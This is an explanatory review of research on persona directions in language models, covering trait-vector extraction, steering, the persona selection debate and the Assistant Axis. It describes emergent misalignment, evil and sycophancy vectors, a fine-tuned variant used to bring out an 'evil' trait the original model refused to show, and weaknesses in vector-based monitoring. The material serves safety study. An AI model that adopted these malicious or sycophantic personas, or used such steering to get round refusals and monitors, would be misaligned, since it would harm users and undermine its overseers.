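# Persona directions and subspaces in instruction-tuned language models: how they are extracted and whether they exist before fine-tuning

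## What a persona direction is and what "pre-existing" can mean

A persona direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations that corresponds to an aspect of character, such as the trait "evil", the role "consultant", or a chatbot's default assistant character. Researchers find one by comparing the model's activations on two contrasting sets of texts, such as cruel and kind answers to the same questions. They can then steer the model by adding the resulting vector to its activations as it writes, which in this example can make its answers crueller. They also use such vectors to watch for changes of character during training and to filter training data.

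Researchers disagree about where these directions come from. A chat model goes through several rounds of training, and a direction in the finished model could have formed in any of them. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that the answer matters in practice, because it determines whether an analysis of a model before its chat training still holds for the chat models that developers make from it.

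### Models and their training

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the current vector. This running vector is the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the activations meant here. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Among the open models listed in *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026), Google's Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers and 3,584 numbers per token, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers per token.

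A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, as a web page might. Post-training turns the base model into an instruct model, or chat model, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate sample conversations. Preference training, commonly done with direct preference optimization (DPO), makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that meet some standard, such as passing a program's check.

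The boundary between the stages is less clear than their names suggest. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing base models, uses "base model" for any model that has only been pretrained, but notes that some developers separate out a late part of pretraining, called "mid-training", that uses a smaller and more specialised set of texts. Xu adds that Qwen-2.5's developers mixed instruction data into pretraining, while Gemma-2's kept the two apart. A Qwen "base" model has therefore already been trained on much of the material that is supposed to come later.

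A narrow fine-tune is additional training, after post-training, on a single kind of data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. Some narrow fine-tunes produce emergent misalignment, which is bad behaviour that extends far beyond the subject of the training data.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. In the notation of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a weight matrix $W_0$ becomes

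$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, the rank $r$ is their shared narrow dimension, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) counts the difference: for an $m \times n$ matrix, full fine-tuning trains $mn$ numbers and LoRA trains $mr + rn$. With a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix and rank 32, that is about 26 million against 328,000.

The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning can change an experiment's result. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) used each method to train the instruct version of Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code, then asked the resulting models questions unrelated to code. The LoRA models gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the fully fine-tuned models.

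### Directions in formulas

Let $h$ be the residual-stream vector of one token at one layer, and let $\hat v = v / \lVert v \rVert$ be a direction $v$ scaled to length 1.

| Term | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Direction (difference of means) | $v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$ | average activation on texts that show the persona, minus the average on contrasting texts |
| Subspace | $S = \{c_1v_1 + \dots + c_kv_k\}$ | everything that $k$ directions can produce by scaling and adding |
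| Cosine similarity | $\cos(a,b) = \dfrac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$ | 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposites |
| Projection | $p = h \cdot \hat v$ | how far an activation lies along the direction |
| Steering | $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$ | push the activation along the direction while the model runs |
| Ablation | $h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$ | delete the part of the activation that lies along the direction |

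Ablating a subspace means applying the last line once for each of a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span it.

The difference of means always returns a vector. Cruel and kind answers have different average activations, but so do texts about cricket and texts about tax. Extracting a vector therefore establishes very little on its own. Its label is justified when the vector sorts new texts correctly or changes what the model writes. Papers also differ in which activations they average. Xu uses the activation at the last token of the prompt, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues average over the tokens of the model's own answer.

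The effect of steering depends on its strength, $\alpha$. In Xu's experiments, Gemma-2 chat models did best at $\alpha = 1$ and degraded sharply at 1.5 and above, while Qwen-2.5 chat models were still improving at 2. Any large added vector can disturb a model, so careful experimenters repeat the run with a random vector of the same length as a control. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also express steering strength as a fraction of the steered model's typical activation length, so that a given setting is roughly comparable across models.

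Cosine similarity is the easiest of these quantities to misread. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in absolute size, so a value of 0.5 looks overwhelming. Real activations, though, vary strongly along a few shared directions, and these inflate the cosine between vectors that otherwise have little in common. Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the space with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations:

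$$\cos_W(a,b) = \frac{a^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}b}{\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}a}\;\sqrt{b^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}b}}.$$

Whitening can drastically lower the cosine similarity between two directions. Drake and Eberstadt compared the misalignment directions of two fine-tunes, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice, and found a raw cosine of 0.57 and a whitened cosine of 0.04.

### What counts as a persona

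Moskvoretskii and colleagues observe that researchers use "persona" interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character", and they do not try to settle the terminology. Anthropic's *persona vectors* page describes the vectors as patterns that control "character traits". In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), a persona is a statement of one attribute in a survey respondent's profile. In this report, a persona is the character that a model's text expresses, a trait is one disposition of that character, and a role is a whole character type, such as a consultant or a ghost.

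Moskvoretskii and colleagues define a persona by behaviour. They describe a disposition in words, write a scoring rubric for it, and have a second model grade each answer from 0 to 100. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define it by source: a persona is the set of latent characteristics, such as values and style, that persist across the documents of one speaker. (Moskvoretskii is an author of both papers, which gives a fair idea of how unsettled the word is.)

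The two definitions divide behavior into personas differently. Minder and colleagues describe someone who writes formally at work and casually with friends. Defined by source, this is one persona, because the person's values stay the same and only the situation changes. A rubric for formality would count the same person as two personas. A rubric for cruelty would group together a sadist, a pantomime villain and an assistant ordered to insult the user once, though nothing persists across the three.

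Anyone can apply the behavioural definition to a single answer. This makes it suitable for difference-of-means extraction, which needs two sets of scored answers. A direction extracted this way is good evidence of a disposition. It takes further tests in other situations to show whether the disposition belongs to a coherent speaker whose other values appear with it.

### Selection or construction

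Anthropic describes two possible origins for the Assistant Axis, the direction from the average role-played character to the default assistant. Post-training might create the axis, or the axis might already exist in the pretrained model and reflect something in the training text.

The best-known answer is the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic set out in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a language model has to represent characters in order to predict text. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, for example, it has to represent what each of them wants and knows, and to continue a forum thread, it has to represent the people posting. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to simulate many characters, real and fictional, human and machine. Post-training then selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Marks,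 Lindsey and Olah trace the idea to several earlier writers.

The formal version of the persona selection model treats pretraining as producing a probability distribution over personas, including hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each training example is evidence about those hypotheses. If the Assistant answers $x$ with $y$, hypotheses that predicted $y$ gain weight and the others lose it. This accounts for emergent misalignment because someone who inserts security holes into code unasked is more likely to be malicious or subversive. Training on such code therefore strengthens the malicious hypotheses, and the model acts maliciously outside coding too.

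Marks and colleagues give two general reasons to expect selection. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities the base model already has. Second, the post-training data consists almost entirely of dialogues in which a plausible, helpful person could have written the replies, so reusing a stock of simulated characters is a simple way to fit it. They compare this to evolution, which adapts an existing forelimb rather than growing a second one from scratch.

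Evidence from inside the models comes from sparse autoencoders, tools that decompose a model's activations into separate features. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on its post-trained version. Behaviour also gives some support. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer, which is easier to explain if the Assistant borrows from human characters. In a more controlled case, *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning only on third-person stories about human characters changed the Assistant's traits, even though the stories never mention the Assistant.

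The opposing view holds that post-training builds new structure. Several of the observations behind it come from Marks and colleagues themselves:

- Networks that start from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behaviour can arise with no stock of characters to draw on.
- Some features appear only in post-trained models. In one study they made up less than 1% of the total, but they concern such things as refusal and questions about the model's emotions, which are close to the heart of what people mean by the Assistant's character.
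- Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a user's message that assigned a pleasant task to heads and a harmful one to tails, and broke off just before the result of the coin flip. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants its base model gave each outcome about 50%. The preference reached into text that the Assistant was not even supposed to be writing.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) offers a smaller piece of evidence. On introspective questions, words such as "philosophy" and "reality" were below a 9% noise floor in the base version of Qwen3-1.7B and reached 34% and 31% in the instruct version. The comparison is weak because the two models received differently formatted prompts, and the base model could not process the chat format. "Experience" and "understanding" were already at about 15% in the base model and roughly doubled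 in the instruct version, which looks more like amplification.

Marks and colleagues also worry that their own evidence may be skewed, because current tools may interpret features inherited from pretraining more easily than features that post-training creates. If so, interpretability researchers will keep finding the inherited features and missing the others. They expect the argument from elicitation to weaken as developers do more post-training. One commenter on their post cites the scenario *AI 2027*, in which heavy reinforcement learning keeps the selected persona but gradually distorts it.

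Much of the measured evidence falls between the two positions. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) concludes that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the base model and later acquires associations such as being an AI. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) finds that the base model of Llama-3.1-8B already has the machinery for agreeing with a stated opinion, and that post-training amplifies the components that carry the opinion.

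How far the two positions conflict depends on how strictly one states the persona selection model. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) infers from it a strong, testable claim that base models should carry all the "ingredients" of the persona that later develops. The original post is more permissive. It allows post-training to teach new abilities, such as the syntax for calling tools, provided the language model then represents the Assistant as knowing them. It does not claim that the Assistant is a single consistent persona, or that understanding the Assistant explains everything the system does. A defender can describe almost any new feature as an extension of the Assistant, and Marks and colleagues list as an open question which kinds of learning the persona selection model rules out. Until someone answers that question, experiments can test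 claims about particular directions much better than they can test the theory as a whole.

### Three dates

"Pre-existing" means nothing until one says what the structure existed before. Papers in this area use the word for three different dates.

In the least demanding sense, "pre-existing" means present before a narrow fine-tune. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts its subspace from a released instruct model with no further training, which shows that the structure was there before anyone trained the model on harmful data. The paper acknowledges that this does not establish whether pretraining or post-training produced the structure, so the result is compatible with both the selection and construction views.

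To show that a structure precedes post-training, researchers need the base model and need to know what it was trained on. Drake and Eberstadt find their misalignment direction in a base Qwen2.5 model. They say it predates post-training, but they don't attribute it to pretraining on human text. Modern pretraining data may already contain text written by aligned chat models, and Qwen's also includes instruction data. A structure in such a base model could therefore come from human writing or from chatbot transcripts added late in pretraining.

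The strongest claim is that a structure forms before most of pretraining has taken place. Testing this requires published checkpoints from during pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 17 such checkpoints from the open model OLMo-3. Their method works only if the model can already write coherent text in the persona, so the earliest checkpoint at which it succeeds shows that the structure had formed by then, though it may have formed earlier.

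A persona direction found in an early checkpoint may not be the same one found in the finished chat model. Training could form a direction in the first weeks, overwrite it, and later form another with much the same effect. To show that the two are the same, researchers need evidence that the direction persisted through training as well as evidence that it formed early.

### Four kinds of evidence

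Suppose a researcher has a persona direction from a chat model and wants to know whether an earlier model already had it. Four sorts of result can bear on this:

- Reading: the earlier model's activations distinguish text that shows the persona from text that does not.
- Transfer: a direction from one model changes the behaviour of the other when researchers add it to the activations.
- Match: directions extracted separately in the two models point the same way.
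- Use: removing the direction changes the model's behaviour, or changes what a course of training produces.

None of these implies the others. Suppose a toy model's residual stream holds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Its later layers produce hostile text when $x$ or $z$ is large, and $y$ has no effect on the output. In the base model, text by a malicious speaker raises only $y$. The direction $(0,1,0)$ then separates malicious from ordinary text perfectly, but adding it doesn't change the output, so there is reading without transfer. If the instruct model also raises only $y$, the two directions have a cosine of 1 but neither affects the output, so there is a match without transfer or use.

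Now suppose that post-training has taught the instruct model to raise $x$ when it plays a villain. Adding its direction $(1,0,0)$ to the base model's activations produces hostile text, so the direction transfers. It does so without match, since its cosine with the base model's own direction is 0, and without reading, since malicious text never moves the base model's activations along $x$. If a narrow fine-tune then raises both $x$ and $z$, $z$ still produces the hostile text after $x$ is removed, so a direction can transfer well without being necessary. In an instruct model where only $x$ moves, removing $x$ stops the hostile text regardless of what the base model did with $x$.

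In real models too, a direction can be extracted from a base model but steer it poorly. Xu extracted a direction for explaining things by analogy, which is a style rather than a persona, from each of seven base models and their instruct versions. In the base version of Gemma-2-9B, steering with this direction raised the quality score to at most 1.36 out of 5, compared with 3.90 in the instruct version. In Qwen-2.5-14B, whose pretraining included instruction data, the scores were 3.05 for the base version and 3.14 for the instruct version.

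Xu concludes that the direction exists in all base models and becomes effective with exposure to instructions. The evidence that it exists in all base models is weak, because the two sets of prompts differ in wording (one asks for an analogy and the other for a technical explanation) and some difference of means was bound to appear. Xu admits that the evidence for the effect of instructions is confounded, because the score includes following instructions. Gemma-2 base models fail at that with or without steering.

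Xu's second measure, the shift in the model's next-token probabilities under steering, avoids this confound but is hard to interpret because Xu explains small shifts in two different ways. Xu takes a shift of at most 0.018 in the Gemma-2-9B base model to mean that the direction is inert, but a shift of 0.004 in the instruct version of Qwen-2.5-32B to mean that it is already wired in.

Drake and Eberstadt ran all four kinds of test on Qwen2.5-32B. They took their main direction from models they had fine-tuned on insecure code. In the base model, it separated misaligned from aligned answers with an AUC of about 0.89, meaning that a random misaligned answer scored higher than a random aligned one 89% of the time. With shuffled labels, the AUC fell to chance. Directions from the base and instruct lines matched modestly, with a raw cosine of about 0.80 and a whitened cosine of 0.31. The direction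 transferred at a low rate to models that shared only pretraining with the source, where injecting it produced 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In the instruct model before any fine-tuning, the same direction produced no misaligned answers out of 800.

A second direction, built by prompting that instruct model without any misaligned fine-tune, behaved quite differently. Injecting it into the instruct model at the same strength raised misaligned answers to 11.5%. But a version of the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice did not depend on this direction. That version gave misaligned answers about 21% of the time at baseline. Removing its own misalignment direction cut them to about 10%, while after removing the prompt-built direction they were 27%.

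"Use" can mean use at run time or use during fine-tuning, and tests of the two can disagree. Removing the medical model's own direction at run time halved the bad behaviour. But when Drake and Eberstadt steered the model away from the misalignment direction during the medical fine-tune, the finished model gave misaligned answers about 28% of the time, compared with 19% without steering.

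## Trait vectors from contrasting prompts

Much of the later work on persona directions adapts a method from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which produces a direction almost automatically from a trait's name and a short description. Chen and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, focusing mainly on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery and agreement) and hallucination (making up facts). According to Anthropic, they also ran experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

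Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues had already subtracted average activations in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), which later papers usually cite as Rimsky et al. (2024). They used the results to steer Llama 2 towards or away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Each pair of texts repeated one multiple-choice question, with one text ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other ending in the other letter. The two texts differ by only one token, so nearly everything else cancels in the subtraction. But the method needs such a question set for every behaviour, and the activations come from a single letter rather than from a model speaking in character. Chen and colleagues replaced the letters with whole answers that the model writes itself.

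### From a description to a vector

1. **Prompts and questions.** A researcher supplies the trait and its description. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, then writes five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that a chat model reads before the user's first message. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other for its opposite. Claude also writes a scoring rubric and 40 questions that leave room for the trait without naming it, such as "What is your view on how to treat animals?" Half of the questions serve for extraction and half for testing.
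2. **Answers.** The model under study answers each of the 20 extraction questions ten times under each system prompt. This gives up to 1,000 answers on each side.
3. **Filtering.** OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. An answer written under a trait prompt stays if it scores above 50, and one written under an opposing prompt stays if it scores below 50.
4. **Averaging.** For each remaining answer, Chen and colleagues average the residual stream over the answer's tokens, leaving out the tokens of the prompt. They then average over all the answers on each side.
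5. **Subtraction.** The trait average minus the other average is the persona vector. There is one for every layer.
6. **Choice of layer.** Chen and colleagues steer with the vectors at different layers and keep the layer where steering works best.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the layer search as coarse, at intervals of four layers. In the 28-layer Qwen model, it picked layer 20 for evil and sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination. In the 32-layer Llama model, it picked layer 16 for all three traits. They also extracted vectors at many points inside both models and found that the direction turned sharply at one layer, 20 in Qwen and 14 in Llama, then held steady until the end, which suggests that the search's choices are not arbitrary.

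The filter matters because chat models don't always follow the system prompt. A model told to be evil may refuse, and without a filter its refusals would go into the "evil" average. The result therefore depends on the judge. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, note that Chen and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, against human ratings. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, ran a similar check when they reused the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Four people read each of 100 answers and chose whether it showed the trait or its opposite. They agreed with one another 76% of the time and with the judge 73% of the time, so the judge did about as well as a human rater on a task where human raters often disagree.

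The cut-off varies between papers that use this method. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, kept the split at 50 and used a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the prompts. *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires a coherence score of at least 50. Geng and colleagues kept only answers that scored above 70 or below 30, and found that stricter selection within that set barely changed how their trait vectors related to one another.

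### A worked example

Suppose a toy model's residual stream holds three numbers. The first rises with cruelty, the second depends on the topic, and the third rises with the length of the answer. Cruel answers average $(4,1,2)$ and kind ones average $(1,1,2)$, so

$$v = (4,1,2) - (1,1,2) = (3,0,0).$$

Both sets of responses answer the same questions, so the subtraction removes the topic. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a newsletter account of the paper, describes the purpose of subtracting as removing whatever the two sets have in common, such as a language or a sentence structure.

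Now let the cruel answers be longer as well, with an average of $(4,1,3)$:

$$v = (4,1,3) - (1,1,2) = (3,0,1).$$

This vector mixes cruelty with length. Its cosine with the pure cruelty direction is $3/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.95, so it looks almost perfect by this measure. But steering with it would make answers longer as well as crueller.

Monitoring suffers more. Scale the vector to length 1 and project three answers onto it:

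| Answer | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Kind, ordinary length | $(1,1,2)$ | 1.58 |
| Mildly cruel, ordinary length | $(2,1,2)$ | 2.53 |
| Kind, very long | $(1,1,5)$ | 2.53 |

The last two can't be distinguished from the projection alone. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because the difference in length is real and a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of it.

The same thing happens in actual language models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. For each concept, it compares a set of examples with a natural mix of topics to an equally large set in which about 90% come from one topic cluster. With the skewed set, a plain mean-shift vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell to 0.306, from 0.565 with the natural mix. Removing the topic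 component from the skewed vector raised the score to 0.583, so the vector still contained the concept.

The repair was possible because the topics were labeled. Chen and colleagues' method controls for topic in advance by asking the same questions under both kinds of prompt. It has no comparable control for features that accompany the trait, such as length in the toy model.

### Steering

According to Anthropic's summary, the models talk about unethical acts when steered with the evil vector, flatter the user when steered with the sycophancy vector, and invent information when steered with the hallucination vector. All three directions therefore have some causal influence on what the models write.

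How strongly a vector can influence a trait depends on how much loss of coherence one accepts. Izawa and colleagues took Chen and colleagues' prompts for evil, sycophancy, hallucination and humour, wrote their own for two more characters ("passionate" and "loser"), and steered the same two models at the recommended layers. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers separately for the trait and for coherence. Stronger steering made the text less coherent whether they amplified or suppressed a trait, but coherence collapsed sooner and more steeply when they amplified it.

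To measure the trade-off, they took the best trait score available at each level of coherence from 80 out of 100 upwards and averaged these scores. The steering had to work against a system prompt that instructed the model to avoid the trait. In Qwen the averages were 14.3 for evil, 22.7 for sycophancy and 17.8 for humour. Because the averages include coherence levels stricter than 80, the best single setting does better than these figures suggest. Even so, much of the dramatic effect of steering seems to come at strengths that also make the text incoherent.

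Ordinary benchmarks can miss this damage. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the steered models' scores fell by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where their prose was incoherent.

Izawa and colleagues then looked for the components that write the persona into the residual stream. In each model, three attention heads (small units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) contributed most to the vector. Steering only those heads in Qwen raised the humour figure from 17.8 to 60.7. They also prompted Qwen to show a trait and zeroed the heads that contributed most in a few layers, starting with layer 20. The trait score dropped sharply, while zeroing random heads had no such effect. This is evidence that the instruct model relies on these heads when it follows an instruction to play a character.

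The same three heads ranked highest for all six characters. Izawa and colleagues call them "Style Modulation Heads" because they change an answer's style with little effect on its factual content. If so, an "evil" vector and a "humorous" vector may share a component for departing from the assistant's normal register, whatever the new register is.

### Predicting what a model will do

A persona vector is also useful if it can predict behaviour without steering. Chen and colleagues first tested this with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. They projected the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer, onto the persona vector. The projections correlated with the trait scores of the answers at $r = 0.75$ to $0.83$.

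Most of this correlation comes from the difference between prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it. Chen and colleagues found more modest correlations among prompts of the same kind. The vectors are good at detecting an explicit instruction to be evil but less reliable at detecting a slight drift toward evil, which a developer monitoring a deployed model would more often want to catch.

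Fine-tuning is a more informative test, because no system prompt names the trait. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a range of datasets. Some contained answers that openly showed evil, sycophancy or hallucination. Others contained only mistakes, such as flawed solutions to school maths problems, but training on these could also make a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. They then measured how far fine-tuning had moved each model's average activation along each trait vector. This shift correlated with the fine-tuned model's score for that trait at $r = 0.76$ to $0.97$.

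As a control, they paired each trait with the vectors of the other traits. These correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.86. The matching vector usually predicts better, so the vectors carry some trait-specific information, but the two ranges overlap. One reason is that, in their data, fine-tuning that makes a model evil often makes it sycophantic and unreliable too, so another trait's vector can still predict well. This control tests whether a vector is specific to its trait, but not how well a random direction would predict. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did test random directions in their steering experiments, along with shuffled controls.

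The vectors can also change the effects of fine-tuning. Subtracting a bad trait's vector from the finished model reduced the trait but also lowered the model's MMLU score. Chen and colleagues got better results by adding the vector while training on the harmful data, then leaving it out when the model was in use. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. The vector already supplies the shift towards evil during training, so the weights learn less of it. The same mechanism seems to have worked in reverse in the medical fine-tune where Drake and Eberstadt's steering backfired, with the weights learning a larger shift to overcome the steering.

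Chen and colleagues also predicted the effect of a dataset before training on it. For every prompt $x_i$ they compared the dataset's answer $y_i$ with the answer $y_i'$ that the model itself would give, using the average activation $a$ over each answer's tokens:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[a(x_i,y_i) - a(x_i,y_i')\bigr]\cdot \hat v.$$

The comparison with the model's own answer keeps the prompt's topic from influencing the result. In tests on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, training on the highest-scoring samples gave a model more of the trait than training on random samples did, and training on the lowest-scoring samples usually gave it less. The pattern held after a judge model removed the samples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining high-scoring samples look harmless to a reader, such as requests for romantic or sexual roleplay,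 which scored high on the sycophancy vector.

### Character or wording

The main weakness of the method is that its two sets of answers differ in wording as well as in character. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) prints some of the answers behind a vector for risk-taking. Asked about a looming deadline, Qwen2.5-7B in its risk-seeking role opened with "Bring it on!" and talked about adrenaline. In its cautious role, it began by saying that a deadline "can be stressful" and then mentioned its own "cautious and risk-averse nature", repeating the wording of the system prompt. The two answers differ in enthusiasm, punctuation and formality as well as in attitude to risk, and the subtraction keeps all of these differences.

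Other traits can enter a trait vector in the same way. Three of the twelve questions in that study asked about planning, deadlines and keeping track of tasks, so the bold character came across as disorganised and the cautious one as tidy. A risk vector built from such answers also captures a difference in conscientiousness.

Kocielnik and colleagues added this vector to four chat models while each model played two gambling games and filled in two personality questionnaires, and compared its effects with those of eight random directions per model. In the games, the vector's effect was not clearly larger than that of the random directions in any of the eight combinations of model and game. On the Big Five personality questionnaire, it raised scores on every scale at once, including conscientiousness, even though the risk-seeking answers had read as careless. The vector therefore seems to have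 made the models more likely to claim traits in general, without making them gamble more. Vectors built from the models' own earlier choices did shift play in every combination, so the models' play could be steered.

This result is a reason for caution about the method, but only weak evidence against Chen and colleagues' vectors. Kocielnik and colleagues call their version a variant, not a reproduction. They used one answer per prompt and question, for a total of 120 per model, and their questions were written for the Big Five rather than for risk. They also left out the judge, so the averages included some answers from OLMo-3-7B, in both roles, objecting that an AI has no personal experiences.

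The original method uses five differently worded prompt pairs to reduce the influence of any single phrase, and the same questions for both prompts in each pair to hold the topic constant. The judge removes refusals and responses that only weakly follow the prompt. Averaging over only the answer tokens keeps the instruction's tokens out of the vector, and testing on held-out questions shows whether the vector fits only the extraction set.

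None of this removes a difference that accompanies the trait in almost every answer. If cruel answers are nearly always blunt, a judge that selects for cruelty also selects for bluntness. Leaving out the prompt's tokens is only a partial fix, because the answer's tokens still attend to the prompt. Their activations may therefore encode the instruction to act evil as well as whatever makes the answer evil.

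More convincing support comes from text that wasn't generated by giving the model opposed instructions. Chen and colleagues' vectors tracked the changes caused by fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuned models had no system prompt asking for evil. Geng and colleagues projected Wikiquote dialogue from 256 fictional characters, none of whom they had used for extraction, onto their trait directions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The resulting profiles agreed with human volunteers' ratings of the characters. Screenwriters and novelists wrote those lines, so the directions can't consist only of quirks in how Qwen acts out a prompt, but they could still include stylistic features that accompany a trait in human writing too. Contrastive teacher forcing addresses this problem more directly. The model reads identical text under both instructions, so differences in the answer's wording can't enter the subtraction.

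### When the model won't play the part

The method needs examples of the trait, and a model with strong safeguards may refuse to write them. Zeng and colleagues found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused whenever the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, so they had no examples of the trait for one side of the subtraction. They then extracted an evil vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model. Adding it to the original model brought out the trait, though some refusals remained in the model's written reasoning. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the direction, because the model may only be refusing to show the trait on request.

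Geng and colleagues had a milder form of the problem. Qwen held back on negative traits when they gave it only a trait word, so they also named a fictional character known for the trait. For cunning, for instance, they asked it to be Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*. This produced more usable answers, but it also brings in the rest of the character, so a vector for cunning may include a good deal about medieval court intrigue. Geng and colleagues limited the risk by using the five characters that volunteers had rated highest on each trait. They also repeated the extraction without names, on the 220 traits for which every version of the prompt had worked. The relations among the trait vectors correlated with the relations among the traits in human ratings at 0.775 with names and 0.635 without, so the names helped, but most of the match did not depend on them.

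A trait vector may also depend on the persona the model was playing during extraction. Chen and colleagues extracted their vectors from the assistant under instructions to behave in a certain way. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that when trait vectors were extracted again under other personas, the same trait, such as assertiveness, had a different direction for each persona, and the differences showed up in steering and detection. This is a problem for monitoring, because a vector from the default assistant could become less reliable just as the model drifts away from that persona.

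### What came before what

Chen and colleagues extracted their vectors from released instruct models, then fine-tuned those models on harmful or mistaken data. Fine-tuning shifted the models along directions that already existed. The directions are therefore "pre-existing" in the least demanding sense, which is that they were present before a narrow fine-tune. They also play a causal role, since steering the models along them during training changed what the models learned.

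Chen and colleagues did not test the pretrained version of either model. They sometimes use "base model" to mean the instruct model before their own fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had to rewrite the system prompts as third-person descriptions of a character before they could use the method on a true base model.

Panickssery and colleagues had already used the older method to extract vectors from the base version of Llama 2 7B and add them to the chat version. The vectors still changed the chat model's answers, most strongly between layers 10 and 15. But they came from answer letters in multiple-choice questions, so the experiment did not test whether vectors for a character that a model acts out in full sentences would transfer in the same way.

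## The Assistant Axis: a space of roles in chat models and their base models

Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for one trait at a time. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues adapted the same pipeline to hundreds of characters to see where a chat model's default character falls among them. The chat models were Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They then ran two experiments on base models to test whether the arrangement of characters exists before post-training.

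### One vector per role

Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4, some human (gamer, consultant) and some not (ghost, hive). Claude wrote five system prompts for each role, and the model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. The questions were ones that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. For the default assistant, the model answered the same questions under four prompts that told it to behave normally, such as "Respond as yourself", and once more with no system prompt.

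GPT-4.1-mini then gave every answer one of three labels. In a "fully role-playing" answer, the model takes on the role and never mentions being an AI. In a "somewhat role-playing" answer, it still identifies as an AI but shows some attributes of the role. The third label, "no role-playing", covers refusals and answers that ignore the role. Lu and colleagues discarded the answers with no role-playing. For each remaining answer, they averaged the activations at the model's middle layer over the answer's tokens. They then averaged the results separately for each of the other two labels, if the role had at least ten answers with that label. One role could therefore produce two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot".

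A role vector is a single average rather than a difference between two averages, as a trait vector is, because a role such as "ghost" has no obvious opposite to subtract. Comparing the role vectors with one another later provides the contrast.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a cloud of points spreads out most. It starts by subtracting the average of all the role vectors, $\bar r$, from each role vector $r_i$. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction of length 1 along which the results vary most:

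$$u_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert = 1}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[(r_i-\bar r)\cdot u\bigr]^2 .$$

PC2 is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to PC1, and so on.

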